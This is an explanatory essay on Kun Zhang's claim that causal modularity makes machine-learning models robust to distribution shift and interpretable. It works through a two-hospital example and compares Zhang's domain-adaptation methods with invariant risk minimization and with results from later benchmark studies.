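# Kun Zhang's argument that causal structure makes learned models robust and interpretable

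## Zhang's claim and the causal ideas it uses

Kun Zhang is a professor of philosophy at Carnegie Mellon University and an affiliate of its machine learning department. He also holds a post at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi. Carnegie Mellon University's *Kun Zhang* lists his main subject as causal discovery, the attempt to work out from data what causes what, together with machine learning that uses the results.

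Machine learning usually relies on the assumption that a model will be used on data with the same probability distribution as its training data, but the two distributions often differ. For example, a model trained on one hospital's records may be used in another hospital, where the patients are older or sicker. Researchers call such a difference distribution shift, and they call each source of data with its own distribution a domain.

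Zhang argues that causal structure is the key to handling these shifts. He holds that separate causal mechanisms produce the data and that each can change without the others, so a shift between domains usually involves changes in only a few of them. Adapting a causal model then means identifying the changed mechanisms and re-estimating only those, while keeping the rest of the model. People can also interpret the model's parts, because they correspond to parts of the real process.

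The point about prediction is the oldest part of Zhang's case. In the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Causal Learning and Machine Learning*, he said he would discuss "why and how underlying causal knowledge helps in learning from heterogeneous data". His 2019 talk, *Learning Causality and Learning with Causality: A Road to Intelligence*, had the same theme. By 2022 he was starting from the separateness of mechanisms, which he calls modularity. In an invited workshop talk that year, *Causal Principles Meet Deep Learning*, he said that modularity "implies properties of minimal changes and independent changes". In his 2024 seminar, *Causal Representation Learning*, he kept that premise and said that a recovered causal process is useful for answering why and how questions, making better decisions, and "adaptive prediction".

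### Causal graphs and mechanisms

A causal graph has a point for each variable and an arrow from A to B wherever A is a direct cause of B, relative to the other variables in the graph. In *Introduction*, the first of a series of lectures in 2023, Zhang defines "cause" in terms of interventions. X is a cause of Y if there are two values x1 and x2 for which P(Y | do(X = x1)) differs from P(Y | do(X = x2)), where do(X = x) means that somebody sets X to x from outside. X and Y are associated if P(Y | X = x1) differs from P(Y | X = x2) for some x1 and x2, without anybody setting X. Zhang gives the example of a smoker with yellow fingers and a cough. Yellow fingers help to predict the cough because smoking causes both, but turning somebody's fingers yellow will not make that person cough.

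Zhang also quotes a more detailed definition of intervention from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. An intervention removes X from the mechanism that normally determines it and substitutes a new one that fixes its value, "while keeping all other mechanisms unperturbed". This last condition is modularity, which means that one causal mechanism can change while the others stay the same. If forcing X to a value also changed how Y responds to X, researchers could learn little from experiments on X about how the undisturbed system works.

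The same idea has a form in probability. For variables X1 to Xn on a causal graph without loops,

P(X1, ..., Xn) = product over i of P(Xi | direct causes of Xi).

*Machine Learning for Causal Inference in Biological Networks* derives this from a model in which each variable is a function of its direct causes and a random noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. A hidden common cause of two variables would break this independence. Each factor in the product represents one causal mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. For a variable with no causes in the graph, the factor is the variable's own distribution, P(Xi).

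This factorization is nothing special as long as the data keep to one distribution, because a joint distribution can be factored in any order. For two variables, P(D, S) equals both P(D) P(S | D) and P(S) P(D | S). The causal order becomes useful when the distribution changes. In *Why did the distribution change?*, Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021) used it to trace a difference between two distributions to particular mechanisms, reasoning that mechanisms "often change independently and sometimes only some of them change".

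Zhang's "implies" is a little strong, because modularity allows mechanisms to change one at a time but doesn't determine how many will change. Suppose a system has ten mechanisms and each changes with probability 0.1 between one domain and the next. A typical shift then alters one of them. If the probability is 0.9 instead, a typical shift alters nine, but the system is just as modular. The assumption of minimal changes, that a shift alters as few mechanisms as possible, is therefore an extra claim about the world, and much of Zhang's argument depends on it.

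### Two hospitals

An invented example shows why it helps to know the causal order. A disease D causes the result S of a test. At two hospitals, the test comes back positive for 80% of patients who have the disease and for 10% of those who do not. The only difference is that 10% of patients have the disease in the first hospital and 40% in the second.

In the first hospital, the share of patients who test positive is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.17. Ill patients account for 0.08 of that, so a patient who tests positive has the disease with probability 0.08 / 0.17, or about 0.47. In the second hospital, the share is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.38, and that probability is 0.32 / 0.38, or about 0.84.

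| Factor | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| *Causal order* | | |
| P(D=1) | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| P(S=1 given D=1) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| P(S=1 given D=0) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| *Reverse order* | | |
| P(S=1) | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| P(D=1 given S=1) | 0.47 | 0.84 |
| P(D=1 given S=0) | 0.02 | 0.13 |

Three numbers specify the whole distribution in either order. Only one of them changed in the causal order, while all three changed in the reverse order, even though the test itself stayed the same.

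By Bayes' rule, P(D | S) is P(S | D) P(D) divided by P(S), and P(S) is the sum of P(S | D) P(D) over the values of D, so every number in the lower half of the table depends on the disease rate. In *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2020) make the general point that if the joint distribution of a label Y and features X is P(Y) P(X | Y), a change in either factor will change both P(X) and P(Y | X). Most classifiers learn P(Y | X) directly, and when Y causes X, a change in just one of those factors can alter it.

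Now suppose a model trained in the first hospital moves to the second, where test results are available but diagnoses are not. This is domain adaptation, prediction in a new domain from which only unlabelled data are available. Left alone, the model will go on giving 0.47 where the right answer is 0.84. But if the engineers know that only the disease rate can have changed, they need one piece of information, the share of positive tests. Call the new disease rate q. Then

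0.38 = 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q,

which gives q = 0.4. With that number in place of the old 0.1, Bayes' rule returns 0.84, and nobody has had to diagnose a single patient in the second hospital. The sum works because ill and healthy patients test positive at different rates. With a useless test, positive equally often in both groups, q would drop out of the equation.

The benefit is larger when there are many variables. Zhang and Gong's team argue that if the changes in different factors are independent, a learner can estimate each one separately, which they call "divide-and-conquer". If the changes are dependent, the learner has to estimate them jointly, and the amount of data it needs grows quickly with the number of variables. Zhang (2023), in *A Causal Perspective of Learning under Heterogeneity*, a later lecture in the same series, describes the benefit as a "compact description"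 of how distributions change.

In his opening lecture, Zhang compared population growth with growth in total food consumption for 174 countries over two successive periods in the 1990s and early 2000s. A straight line predicting food consumption from population had a slope of 0.92 in one period and 1 in the other, while the line for the opposite prediction had slopes of 0.64 and 0.44. The relation was much steadier in the direction most people would call causal, and Zhang's slide has the comment "Invariance!" The example illustrates the idea fairly well, but the intercepts of both lines moved by about 0.9, so part of the supposedly stable mechanism shifted too.

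### Where the causal direction misleads

The answer q = 0.4 depends on the assumption that only the disease rate changed between the hospitals. If the disease rate in the second hospital were still 0.1 but the test there had become less reliable, so that one in three healthy patients tested positive, the share of positive tests would again be 0.08 + 0.30 = 0.38. The unlabelled data would look the same, but a patient who tested positive would have the disease with probability 0.21 instead of 0.84. To choose between these probabilities, someone has to know which mechanism changed, or find out from further domains. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that when P(X | Y) may change freely, the unlabelled data from the new domain do not in general determine it.

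They also describe a case in which following the causal arrow gives the wrong answer. Disease causes symptoms, but patients go to different clinics according to how severe their symptoms are. Among 1,000 people with the first hospital's rates, 170 test positive, 80 of them ill, and 830 test negative, 20 of them ill. If a specialist clinic sees everyone who tested positive and one in five of those who tested negative, it has 336 patients, 84 of them ill. The share of its positive patients who have the disease is still 80 in 170, or 0.47. But 95% of its ill patients have a positive test, up from 80%, and so do 36% of its healthy ones, up from 10%. The selection of patients has therefore changed P(S | D) but left the reverse factor, P(D | S), the same. An engineer who relied on the causal direction and repeated the earlier calculation would estimate the clinic's disease rate at 0.58, when it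 is 0.25.

The disease and the test behave the same way at the clinic, but the mix of patients is different. To handle such changes, Zhang's team learn from several domains a graph that records which factors change and which do not. They drop the requirement that the graph be causal, so its arrows may run against the direction of causation. Such a graph is also easier to learn, since in their words it is "notoriously difficult to find causal relations based on observational data" without strong assumptions. Experiments would settle many of these causal questions, but Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019) point out in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* that experiments are often difficult or impossible to carry out.

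On a slide in his 2023 lecture on heterogeneity, Zhang wrote that causality helps with transfer from one domain to another, that it is hard to find, and that it is "perhaps not necessary to achieve transferability". His example was Pavlov's dog, which learns to salivate at whatever regularly accompanies its food. The dog can predict the food without knowing why it arrives, as long as the routine lasts.

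This concession matters for interpretability, which depends on finding the true causes or something close to them. If a graph with non-causal arrows is enough for adaptation, then a model's success at adapting is weak evidence that it has found those causes.

### Interpretable, transparent and trustworthy

Unlike the variables in the hospital example, pixels don't come with names. In his 2024 seminar Zhang described measured variables such as image pixels and questionnaire answers as "reflections of the underlying causal variables". These causal variables are latent, meaning that nobody has measured them, but they help produce the data. Zhang wants to recover them and the relations between them, with the condition, stated in the 2022 workshop talk, that "under appropriate assumptions, the learned representations are consistent with the underlying causal process". Without some such guarantee,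 a network could reproduce the pixels perfectly from internal variables that match nothing in the scene.

Zhang's introductory lecture illustrates the goal with two videos. From a video of pedestrians' outlines, a model learned three variables, which he interpreted as movement in one direction, movement at right angles to it, and size. From a video of five balls joined by invisible springs, another set of learned variables corresponded to the balls' coordinates. He chose both videos because they are simple and easy to interpret. The labels are his own interpretation of what each variable tracks, and interpreting variables would be much harder for, say, the causes of a patient's depression than for a bouncing ball.

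Zhang's best-known summary of his position comes from an interview, MBZUAI's *Creating certainty through uncertainty* (2022), in which he called causality "an essential component of artificial intelligence that is interpretable, transparent, and trustworthy". He did not define the three adjectives, but his other remarks suggest what he meant. He said in the same interview that his group tries to recover the processes behind data "so that we can understand what is really going on", which is close to what he means by interpretable. His MBZUAI profile page, *Kun Zhang*, gives his aim as making causal learning and reasoning "transparent in science, AI systems, and human society". By trustworthy, he seems to mean reliable. In MBZUAI's *Towards trustworthy generative AI* (2023), he complained that the field concentrates on prediction and neglects "the truth", and he gave the example of medicine,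 where a system has to find how genes really affect one another.

Interpretability here primarily means understanding the process in the world that generated the data. Many AI researchers instead use the term to mean explaining the computations inside a trained network. Explaining those computations also explains the process only if the network's internal variables match the causes in the world.

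In MBZUAI's *Exciting year ahead for Zhang in Abu Dhabi* (2022), Zhang said that "AI systems are reshaping the world, which itself is a causal problem." Part of his 2023 lecture on heterogeneity covered fairness in lending and in predictions of reoffending. These remarks do not amount to a position on wider risks from AI, and his published case for causal structure concerns reliability and transparency.

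## From 2012: finding the mechanism that changed, compared with invariant risk minimization

The calculation for the second hospital worked because unlabelled test results contained information about the disease rate. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) argued that whether unlabelled data help in this way depends on the causal direction. Zhang co-wrote the paper at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen and was still teaching from it in 2023.

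The argument assumes that the mechanism P(effect | cause) contains no information about P(cause). When a model predicts an effect Y from its cause X, extra unlabelled examples of X improve the estimate of P(X) but don't help predict Y, because P(X) is uninformative about P(Y | X). In anticausal prediction, as the team call it, Y is the cause and X the effect, so P(X) depends on both the mechanism and the frequency of each label. Their example is handwriting, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image. If images of the same digit form a cluster, unlabelled images help locate the boundaries between clusters.

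Schölkopf and colleagues re-analysed results from three earlier studies, without proving any theorems or running new experiments. They found support for the hypothesis, but the evidence is thin. The regression charts that Zhang reproduced in his 2023 lecture on heterogeneity cover only nine datasets in which the features cause the target and seven in which they do not.

### Reweighting the old data

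In 2013 Zhang, Schölkopf and two colleagues turned the anticausal case into a method, in *Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift*. On the paper's poster, which Zhang included in the same lecture, they classified shifts by what changes between the old domain and the new one:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) |
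| Target shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) |
| Conditional shift | P(X given Y) | P(Y) |
| Generalized target shift | P(Y) and P(X given Y) | Neither factor |

The two hospitals are a case of target shift. To correct for it, the method gives every old example with label y the weight β(y) = P_new(y) / P_old(y), and then trains on the weighted examples. Nobody knows P_new(y), because the new examples have no labels, but the right weights must satisfy

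sum over y of β(y) P_old(y) P(x | y) = P_new(x),

and the unlabelled data give an estimate of the right-hand side. For the hospitals the weights are 4 for ill patients and 2/3 for healthy ones, since 4 × 0.08 + 2/3 × 0.09 = 0.38.

An image has too many possible values to match one by one, so Zhang's team compare averages of a large family of functions of X. The family is rich enough that two distributions agree on all the averages only if they are identical. The team choose the weights that bring the two sets of averages as close together as possible. The method requires every label in the new domain to occur in the old one, and it fails if two different label distributions would produce the same P(x), as with the useless test.

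Generalized target shift needs a further assumption, because an unrestricted change in P(X | Y) could explain almost anything. The team assumed that within each class every feature may only be moved and stretched, so that X_new = w(Y) X + b(Y), and they estimated w, b and the weights by the same matching. They tried this on remote-sensing images from two separate areas, training a classifier on one area and testing it on the other. These were the error rates:

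| Correction | Area 1 to area 2 | Area 2 to area 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.73% | 26.36% |
| Covariate shift | 20.73% | 25.32% |
| Target shift | 20.41% | 26.28% |
| Generalized target shift | 11.96% | 13.56% |

Modelling the change roughly halved the errors only when the team allowed both factors to change. Correcting the class frequencies alone gained less than half a percentage point. So a user who assumes the wrong kind of shift gets almost no benefit, and in this case the assumption with the fewest changes was wrong.

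### Finding which mechanism changed

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, tried to learn from the data which mechanisms change. They add the domain index C, such as the hospital's number, as another variable. Then they remove the edge between two variables if tests show they are independent given some set of the others. Any variable still connected to C has a mechanism that differs between domains.

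In the hospital example, the share of positive tests differs between hospitals, so S and C are associated. But the test works equally well in both places, so S and C are independent given D. The method therefore removes the edge between S and C and keeps the one between D and C. It correctly concludes that the disease rate changed and the test did not.

The domain index also helps orient the edges. Nothing in the data can affect which hospital is which, so the arrow runs from C to D. If S also caused D, knowing D would make S and C dependent, because D would be their common effect. S and C are independent given D, so the remaining arrow runs from D to S.

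This reasoning isn't enough when both mechanisms change. Suppose the disease rate and the test's accuracy both vary across many hospitals, for unrelated reasons. Then P(D) and P(S | D) change independently. In the reverse direction, P(S) and P(D | S) each depend on both the disease rate and the test's accuracy, so they tend to change together. Huang and colleagues measure the dependence between the changes in each direction and choose the direction where it is weaker. This step needs many domains or a long time series, because dependence between changes can't be measured from only two hospitals.

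In this approach, changes across domains can sometimes show which of two variables is the cause, which conditional-independence tests on a single distribution can't do. Ignoring a shift can also make a standard method fail. In the team's example, a variable equals 0.3 times its cause plus noise in one dataset and 0.7 times its cause plus noise in another. When the datasets are merged, the error left after fitting a single line is no longer independent of the cause, so a standard method that relies on this independence can't find the right direction.

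The team assume faithfulness, meaning that independences in the data reflect the graph and are not coincidences. The method therefore explains the data with as few changing mechanisms as possible. That may still be most of them, so the method doesn't guarantee that shifts are small. It also doesn't protect against selection. At the specialist clinic that chose its patients by their test results, D would be independent of C given S, so the same tests would give an arrow from S to D, against the causal direction.

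### From the graph to a prediction

In their 2020 paper on domain adaptation, Zhang and colleagues used such a graph to predict labels in a new domain. They attach to each changing factor a variable θ, which has one value for all the data in a domain and may have another value elsewhere. In the hospital example there is a single θ, the disease rate. The procedure has four steps:

1. Learn from several labelled domains the graph and the set of factors that change.
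2. Train a neural network to generate each variable from its parents in the graph, with θ as an extra input if the factor changes.
3. Estimate from the unlabelled data in the new domain which values of θ are plausible there.
4. Predict each label by averaging P(y | x, θ) over those values.

Only the factors for Y and for the variables Y points to need adapting, which can save a lot of work when there are many features.

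Averaging over θ also partly solves a problem from the hospital example, where either a higher disease rate or a less reliable test could produce 38% positive results. If disease rates varied a lot across earlier domains and test accuracy hardly varied, the method will rate a change in the disease rate as more likely. It would still give the wrong explanation for a hospital with an unusually bad test.

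The largest gains came in locating a device in a hallway from Wi-Fi signal strength. There were 19 possible locations, and the team trained on two time periods and tested on a third. Their method was right 70.8%, 84.5% and 83.0% of the time in the three versions of the task, while the best alternative in each reached 46.8%, 48.7% and 43.6%. They chose this task partly because the graph was fairly stable over time, as the method assumes. On blood cells from new patients, the method barely beat a neural network trained on the pooled data, scoring 96.8% against 95.7% when there were three source patients.

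The team also tested their method on four collections of digit images, where it did much better than its rivals on two of the three tasks and slightly worse on the easiest. But they set the graph by hand, as an arrow from label to image, so these results don't test the discovery step. On simulated data, where the correct graph was known to exist, the method had the highest average accuracy throughout, but only one of the six significance tests against its two strongest rivals gave a p-value below 0.05.

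### Invariant risk minimization

All of these methods need data from the new domain. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) proposed a method for domain generalization, where no such data are available during training. Their example is a classifier that learns to recognize cows by the green pasture behind them and then fails on a cow at the beach. They want the classifier to ignore the pasture because its link to cows varies between sources of data, which they call environments.

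Invariant risk minimization (IRM) learns a feature map Φ and a classifier w that takes the features as input. With R_e for the average loss in training domain e, the objective is

minimize over Φ and w: sum over e of R_e(w ∘ Φ),

subject to w being an optimal classifier for the features Φ in every training domain separately.

This constraint is hard to enforce, so the practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty of λ times the squared gradient of R_e(w · Φ) with respect to w. The penalty is zero when slightly rescaling the predictions would not improve them in any training domain.

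The team tested IRM on coloured images of handwritten digits. They labelled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. They coloured each digit red or green so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training domain, 90% in the other and 10% in the test domain. Plain training on the pooled data gave 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, because the model had learned to rely on colour. IRM gave 70.8% and 66.9%. The best possible predictor that ignores colour would get 75%.

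This is an impressive result for a method that never saw the test domain. But colour in that domain was very informative once reversed. A method that modelled the change could find from unlabelled test images that colour matches the label suggested by the digit's shape only 30% of the time. Since the shape-based label is right 75% of the time, the share a of images whose colour matches the true label satisfies 0.75a + 0.25(1 − a) = 0.30, so a = 0.1. Predicting the opposite of what the colour suggests would then be right 90% of the time.

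If the two hospitals are IRM's training domains, with squared loss and no restriction on w, the best classifier predicts the share of patients who are ill at each value of the feature. Since S has only two values, a feature computed from it either separates them or is constant. If it separates them, the best prediction after a positive test is 0.47 in one hospital and 0.84 in the other. If it is constant, the best predictions are 0.1 and 0.4. Neither feature gives an invariant predictor, so IRM's constraint has no solution. The practical version of IRM would still return a predictor, but the only predictor with zero penalty in both hospitals gives every patient a disease probability of zero. Someone who models the change can instead work out a third hospital's disease rate from its share of positive tests, as before.

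Arjovsky and colleagues did not claim that IRM would work in this case. Their theory covers domains in which the average of Y given its direct causes stays the same, and a new disease rate violates that condition. IRM has the advantage when a hospital needs a prediction for its first patient, before it has any local test results to learn from.

This section compares methods and does not describe a dispute between Zhang and the inventors of IRM. In the 2020 paper, Zhang and colleagues contrasted their work with methods that keep only invariant features, and said that theirs can also adapt the changing ones. A slide in Zhang's 2023 lecture has the motto "Detect, model, utilize changes", but it also lists papers he co-wrote on learning invariant features, including work from 2013 to 2016 on features whose distribution given the label, P(feature | Y), is the same in every domain.

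IRM looks for invariance in P(Y | feature) instead, and which approach is right depends on the causal direction. Schölkopf and Zhang's 2012 paper treats a digit's label as the cause of its image. The IRM paper closes with an invented dialogue in which a student objects that most supervised learning predicts labels people assigned after looking at the pixels, so the image causes the label. Both descriptions are reasonable, and which one applies may depend on how the dataset was made.

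IRM's original guarantee covered only linear models and required the number of training domains to grow with the size of the model. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), by Rosenfeld and colleagues, identified major cases in which IRM fails. Also in 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both worked on IRM, compared many methods for domain generalization on image datasets and found that none, including IRM, consistently beat plain training.

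Researchers still build on the idea. *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025), for example, extends it to learning without labels. But Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, report that plain training often beats invariance methods on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the training domains usually don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features, and that even known invariant features may predict poorly in the target domain.

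The benchmarks may be partly at fault. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* (Salaudeen et al., 2024) argues that a benchmark is a fair test only if misleading correlations reverse or become much weaker in the new domain. The coloured digits meet this condition by design.

### Causal features on sixteen real tasks

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the wider belief behind IRM that models based on causes transfer better. They took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, each with data from several domains. For each task, they used earlier research to identify the features that almost certainly influence the target, a broader set that also includes those that arguably do, and any that the target influences. Of the 25 features in the diabetes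 task, 4 were causal, 17 were at least arguably causal and 6 were effects of diabetes. In the task of predicting deaths in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features were clearly causal.

They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, tuned them on the original domains and measured their accuracy in a new one. In all 16 tasks, the best model with all the features was more accurate than the best model with causal features, in both the original and new domains. The models with causal features also didn't lose less accuracy in the new domain. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy there. IRM and similar methods, which could run on the eight tasks with enough training domains, typically did no better than standard models trained on causal features. The differences were sometimes small, and for diabetes the plotted accuracies in the new domain differ by at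 most about one percentage point.

This is strong evidence against the advice to discard every feature that isn't a cause. It also weakens the case for IRM, whose theory says that the predictor with the best worst-case error uses only the direct causes of Y. Nastl and Hardt don't dispute the theory, but they doubt that real tabular data meets its assumptions, and they place the burden of proof on its supporters.

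The study doesn't directly test Zhang's method, because none of the models used unlabelled data from the new domain to work out which mechanism had changed. His method also keeps the effects of the target as features, which reduces error in the two-hospital example. That example was built to favour causal reasoning, but the disease has no measured causes in it, so a model restricted to causes must give everybody a 0.1 probability of disease. In the second hospital, its mean squared error is 0.33, compared with 0.18 for a model that uses the test result without adapting and 0.12 for one that adapts to the new disease rate.

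A reply, *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), points out that in these datasets the relation between some causal features and the target changed from domain to domain, while some non-causal features were stable. That would explain why using all the features worked better. It is also a problem for Zhang, though less so than for IRM, because his method allows the target's own mechanism to change. But the method needs such changes to be few or regular enough to estimate from unlabelled data, and Nastl and Hardt's results provide no evidence that they are.

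A few labelled examples from the new domain would make the problem easier. Kostin and colleagues study linear models where causal knowledge has narrowed the choice to several candidate sets of features, such as the causes alone, or the causes plus one symptom that may not have shifted. They prove that the critical gap in error between the best candidate and the rest is about log(number of candidates) / n, where n is the number of labelled examples. If the gap is well above that and there are enough data from the old domain, their procedure can exploit the best candidate. If the gap is smaller, no algorithm can do so reliably. Larger shifts tend to widen the gap, so causal knowledge is most useful when a mechanism has changed a lot. This is compatible with Zhang's assumption of minimal changes, which limits how many mechanisms change, not how much each one changes.

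## From 2019: recovering hidden causes and interpreting them

So far Zhang's methods have dealt with measured variables such as a disease and a test result. He points out that pixels and questionnaire answers only reflect the causes of interest. Repainting a pixel in a photograph of a cow does not affect the cow, and changing an answer on a questionnaire does not affect how tired the respondent is. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, note that intervening on a pixel is generally not meaningful. An argument about mechanisms therefore has to be about the latent variables behind such data.

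Questionnaires are the easier case, because the equations can be linear. In 2019 and 2020, Zhang and several co-authors published methods for finding hidden causes behind questionnaire answers. Suppose a teacher's exhaustion L affects three answers, X1 = aL + E1, X2 = bL + E2 and X3 = cL + E3, where the E terms are independent noise. Then cX2 − bX3 = cE2 − bE3, which does not contain L and is therefore independent of X1. An analyst can check this without measuring L, since b/c equals Cov(X1, X2) / Cov(X1, X3). By searching for such combinations, the method groups answers that share a hidden cause, then works out an order among the causes. In his 2023 lecture on hidden variables, Zhang reported that its results on 28 measures of teacher burnout agreed with a model that experts had proposed.

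### When the data fix the hidden variables

Latent variables are identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions fix them, up to harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling. The standard example of failure is a rotation. Let Z1 and Z2 be independent Gaussian variables with variance 1, and rotate them by 45 degrees:

W1 = (Z1 + Z2) / √2, W2 = (Z2 − Z1) / √2.

W1 and W2 are also independent Gaussians with variance 1. Each blends the two real causes, Z1 and Z2, but an analyst who sees only mixtures of Z1 and Z2 can explain the mixtures equally well with either pair, and more data from the same distribution won't show which pair is real.

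A second domain can rule out the rotated pair if we assume that the latent variables are independent in every domain. Suppose Z1 still has variance 1 there but Z2 has variance 4. The covariance of W1 and W2 is then (4 − 1) / 2 = 1.5, so they are not independent. For a rotation by any angle θ, the covariance is 1.5 sin 2θ, which is zero only at multiples of 90 degrees, and those rotations just swap the variables or flip their signs. The two variances must change by different factors for this to work. If both rose to 4, the rotation would be as undetectable as before.

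Images require a nonlinear version, X = g(Z), where g is an unknown and possibly very complicated function. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in 1999 that independence is then far too weak an assumption, because many different sets of independent variables can produce the same data. Zhang's lecture covers two remedies. The first uses changes across domains, as in the rotation example. The second assumes a sparse structure, in which each latent variable is the only common cause of some set of measured variables. If Z1 is the only latent variable that affects both X1 and X4, that pattern identifies Z1. The second remedy fails if two latent variables affect exactly the same measurements.

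Yao, Chen and Zhang (2022) showed in *Temporally Disentangled Representation Learning* that, for video, time delays can replace domains, because the past state of the hidden variables changes the distribution of their present state. Their theorem requires every influence between hidden variables to take time, so it doesn't cover causes that act within a single frame.

### Splitting images into changing and invariant parts

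Kong, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation*, a paper from Zhang's group, applied these ideas to image classification. Their method, iMSDA, learns from labelled images in several styles and unlabelled images in a new one. It assumes that

x = g(z_c, z_s), with z_s = f_u(z̃_s).

Here x is the image, and z_c is the invariant part, which has the same distribution in every domain. The changing part, z_s, comes from a common version, z̃_s, through a function f_u. Each domain u has its own f_u, which can only stretch or shift each variable, keeping its values in the same order. Suppose brightness averages 4 in photographs with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 in sketches with a standard deviation of 2. A photograph with brightness 5 and a sketch with brightness 12 have the same common value, 1, because each is one standard deviation above its domain's average.

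The label depends only on z_c and z̃_s, so one classifier can work in every domain. Invariant risk minimization would tend to discard brightness if its relation to the label varied, whereas iMSDA converts brightness to a common scale and keeps using it. The model also assumes that label frequencies stay the same, so it is a method for conditional shift in the 2013 classification. It doesn't cover the two hospitals, where only the disease rate changed.

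The theorem assumes that g is invertible, that the densities are smooth and positive, and that the latent variables are independent of one another within each domain. If n_s of them change across domains, it also requires 2n_s + 1 domains that differ in sufficiently varied ways. Under these conditions, any model of this form that reproduces the data in all domains recovers each changing variable, up to reordering and an invertible transformation. It recovers the invariant variables only as a block. The block contains the right information, but its individual coordinates may be arbitrary mixtures of the invariant variables.

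The number 2n_s + 1 comes from counting equations. Kong and colleagues ask whether a true variable could depend on two recovered variables at once. Matching the distributions gives one equation per domain, and subtracting the first domain's equation from the others removes everything that doesn't change across domains. This leaves two unknowns for each changing variable, so 2n_s domains beyond the first are enough to force all the unknowns to zero, which rules out that dependence.

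In practice, the team train an encoder network that turns an image into latent variables and a decoder that turns them back into an image. The training objective has three parts. The first penalizes wrong labels on the old domains, and the second rewards confident predictions on the unlabelled new one. The third enforces the theorem's model by making the latent variables reconstruct the images and pushing z_c and z̃_s towards independent standard Gaussians.

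They tested the method on two collections with four domains each: PACS, which has photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and Office-Home, which has art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. Each domain in turn served as the new one. These were the average accuracies in 2022:

| Method | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival | 91.25% | 74.11% |
| iMSDA, first part only | 82.11% | 67.20% |
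| iMSDA, first and second parts | 92.01% | 75.77% |
| iMSDA, all three parts | 93.48% | 76.19% |

The full method beat its rivals on average, though it scored lower on clip art (61.4% against 64.2%). The first two parts alone were enough to beat the best rival on both collections. Most of the improvement came from rewarding confident predictions, which other methods also do. The part that enforces the causal model added only 1.5 points on PACS and 0.4 on Office-Home.

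The theorem doesn't strictly apply to these experiments either. On PACS, the team allowed four changing variables out of 64, and the theorem requires nine domains for that many. PACS has four domains, which is enough for only one changing variable. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may still have recovered the variables, but nobody can check this on real images. In simulations with two changing variables, where the theorem requires five domains, the average correlation between true and recovered changing variables was 0.67 with three domains, 0.80 with five and 0.91 with nine.

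Kong and colleagues also varied the number of changing variables. Accuracy on PACS was 92.7% with two, 93.5% with four and 92.1% with eight. They present this as support for minimal changes, but the support is weak because the differences are smaller than the reported variation in the results for two and eight variables.

The group's successor to iMSDA, *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026), allows the label to have effects as well as causes among the latent variables. It separates three sets of these variables: the label's causes, its effects, and the other causes of those effects. For a disease, these might be age, a fever, and another illness that also causes fever. The theory recovers each set as a block rather than recovering the individual variables exactly. It adapts the idea of minimal changes by assuming that a few parameters govern how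 the relevant distributions vary between domains. The learner estimates those parameters from the old domains and uses them to work out the relation between image and label in the new one.

### Relations among hidden variables

It is strange for a causal theory to assume that the latent variables are independent within each domain, because this means that none of them causes another. Zhang, Xie and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024). They asked what a learner can recover when the latent variables influence one another in unknown ways and nobody has carried out experiments.

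A moralized graph is made from a causal graph by connecting any two variables that have a common effect and then removing all the arrowheads. Suppose an infection and a drug can each cause a fever, and neither causes the other. The causal graph has two arrows, both pointing to fever, but the moralized graph is a triangle of lines without arrowheads. Nobody could tell from the triangle alone that fever is the effect, or that giving the drug has no influence on the infection.

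The theorem also limits how far the recovered variables can mix. Each recovered variable is a function of one true variable and possibly of that variable's "intimate neighbours", which are the neighbours connected to all its other neighbours. In the triangle, all three variables are intimate neighbours of each other, so all three may be mixed together. In a chain where A causes B and B causes C, the learner recovers B without mixing, but its versions of A and C may each depend partly on B.

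For this result, Zhang and colleagues assume that the mixing function is smooth and invertible, and that the learner chooses the model with the fewest connections among those that fit. They also need at least 2n + m + 1 sufficiently different distributions, where n is the number of latent variables and m is the number of connections in the moralized graph. The chain needs nine distributions and the triangle ten. A model with 64 latent variables would need at least 129.

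This requirement is in tension with minimal changes. Each change can be small, but together the changes across all domains must affect every variable and every connection. A mechanism that never changes helps with prediction but can make the hidden variables harder to identify.

The assumptions concern unmeasured variables, so the data can't confirm them. Although a poor fit would count against the model, a good fit doesn't show that the mixing is invertible. Invertibility means that different states of the world never produce the same image, and it fails whenever one object hides another.

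### What "interpretable" amounts to

A latent variable is interpretable in Zhang's sense if it corresponds to one factor in the process that produced the data and a person can tell which factor it is. His lecture has an example with handwritten characters. Each recovered variable has a row of images generated by varying its value, and four of the rows are labeled line thickness, angle, upper width and height.

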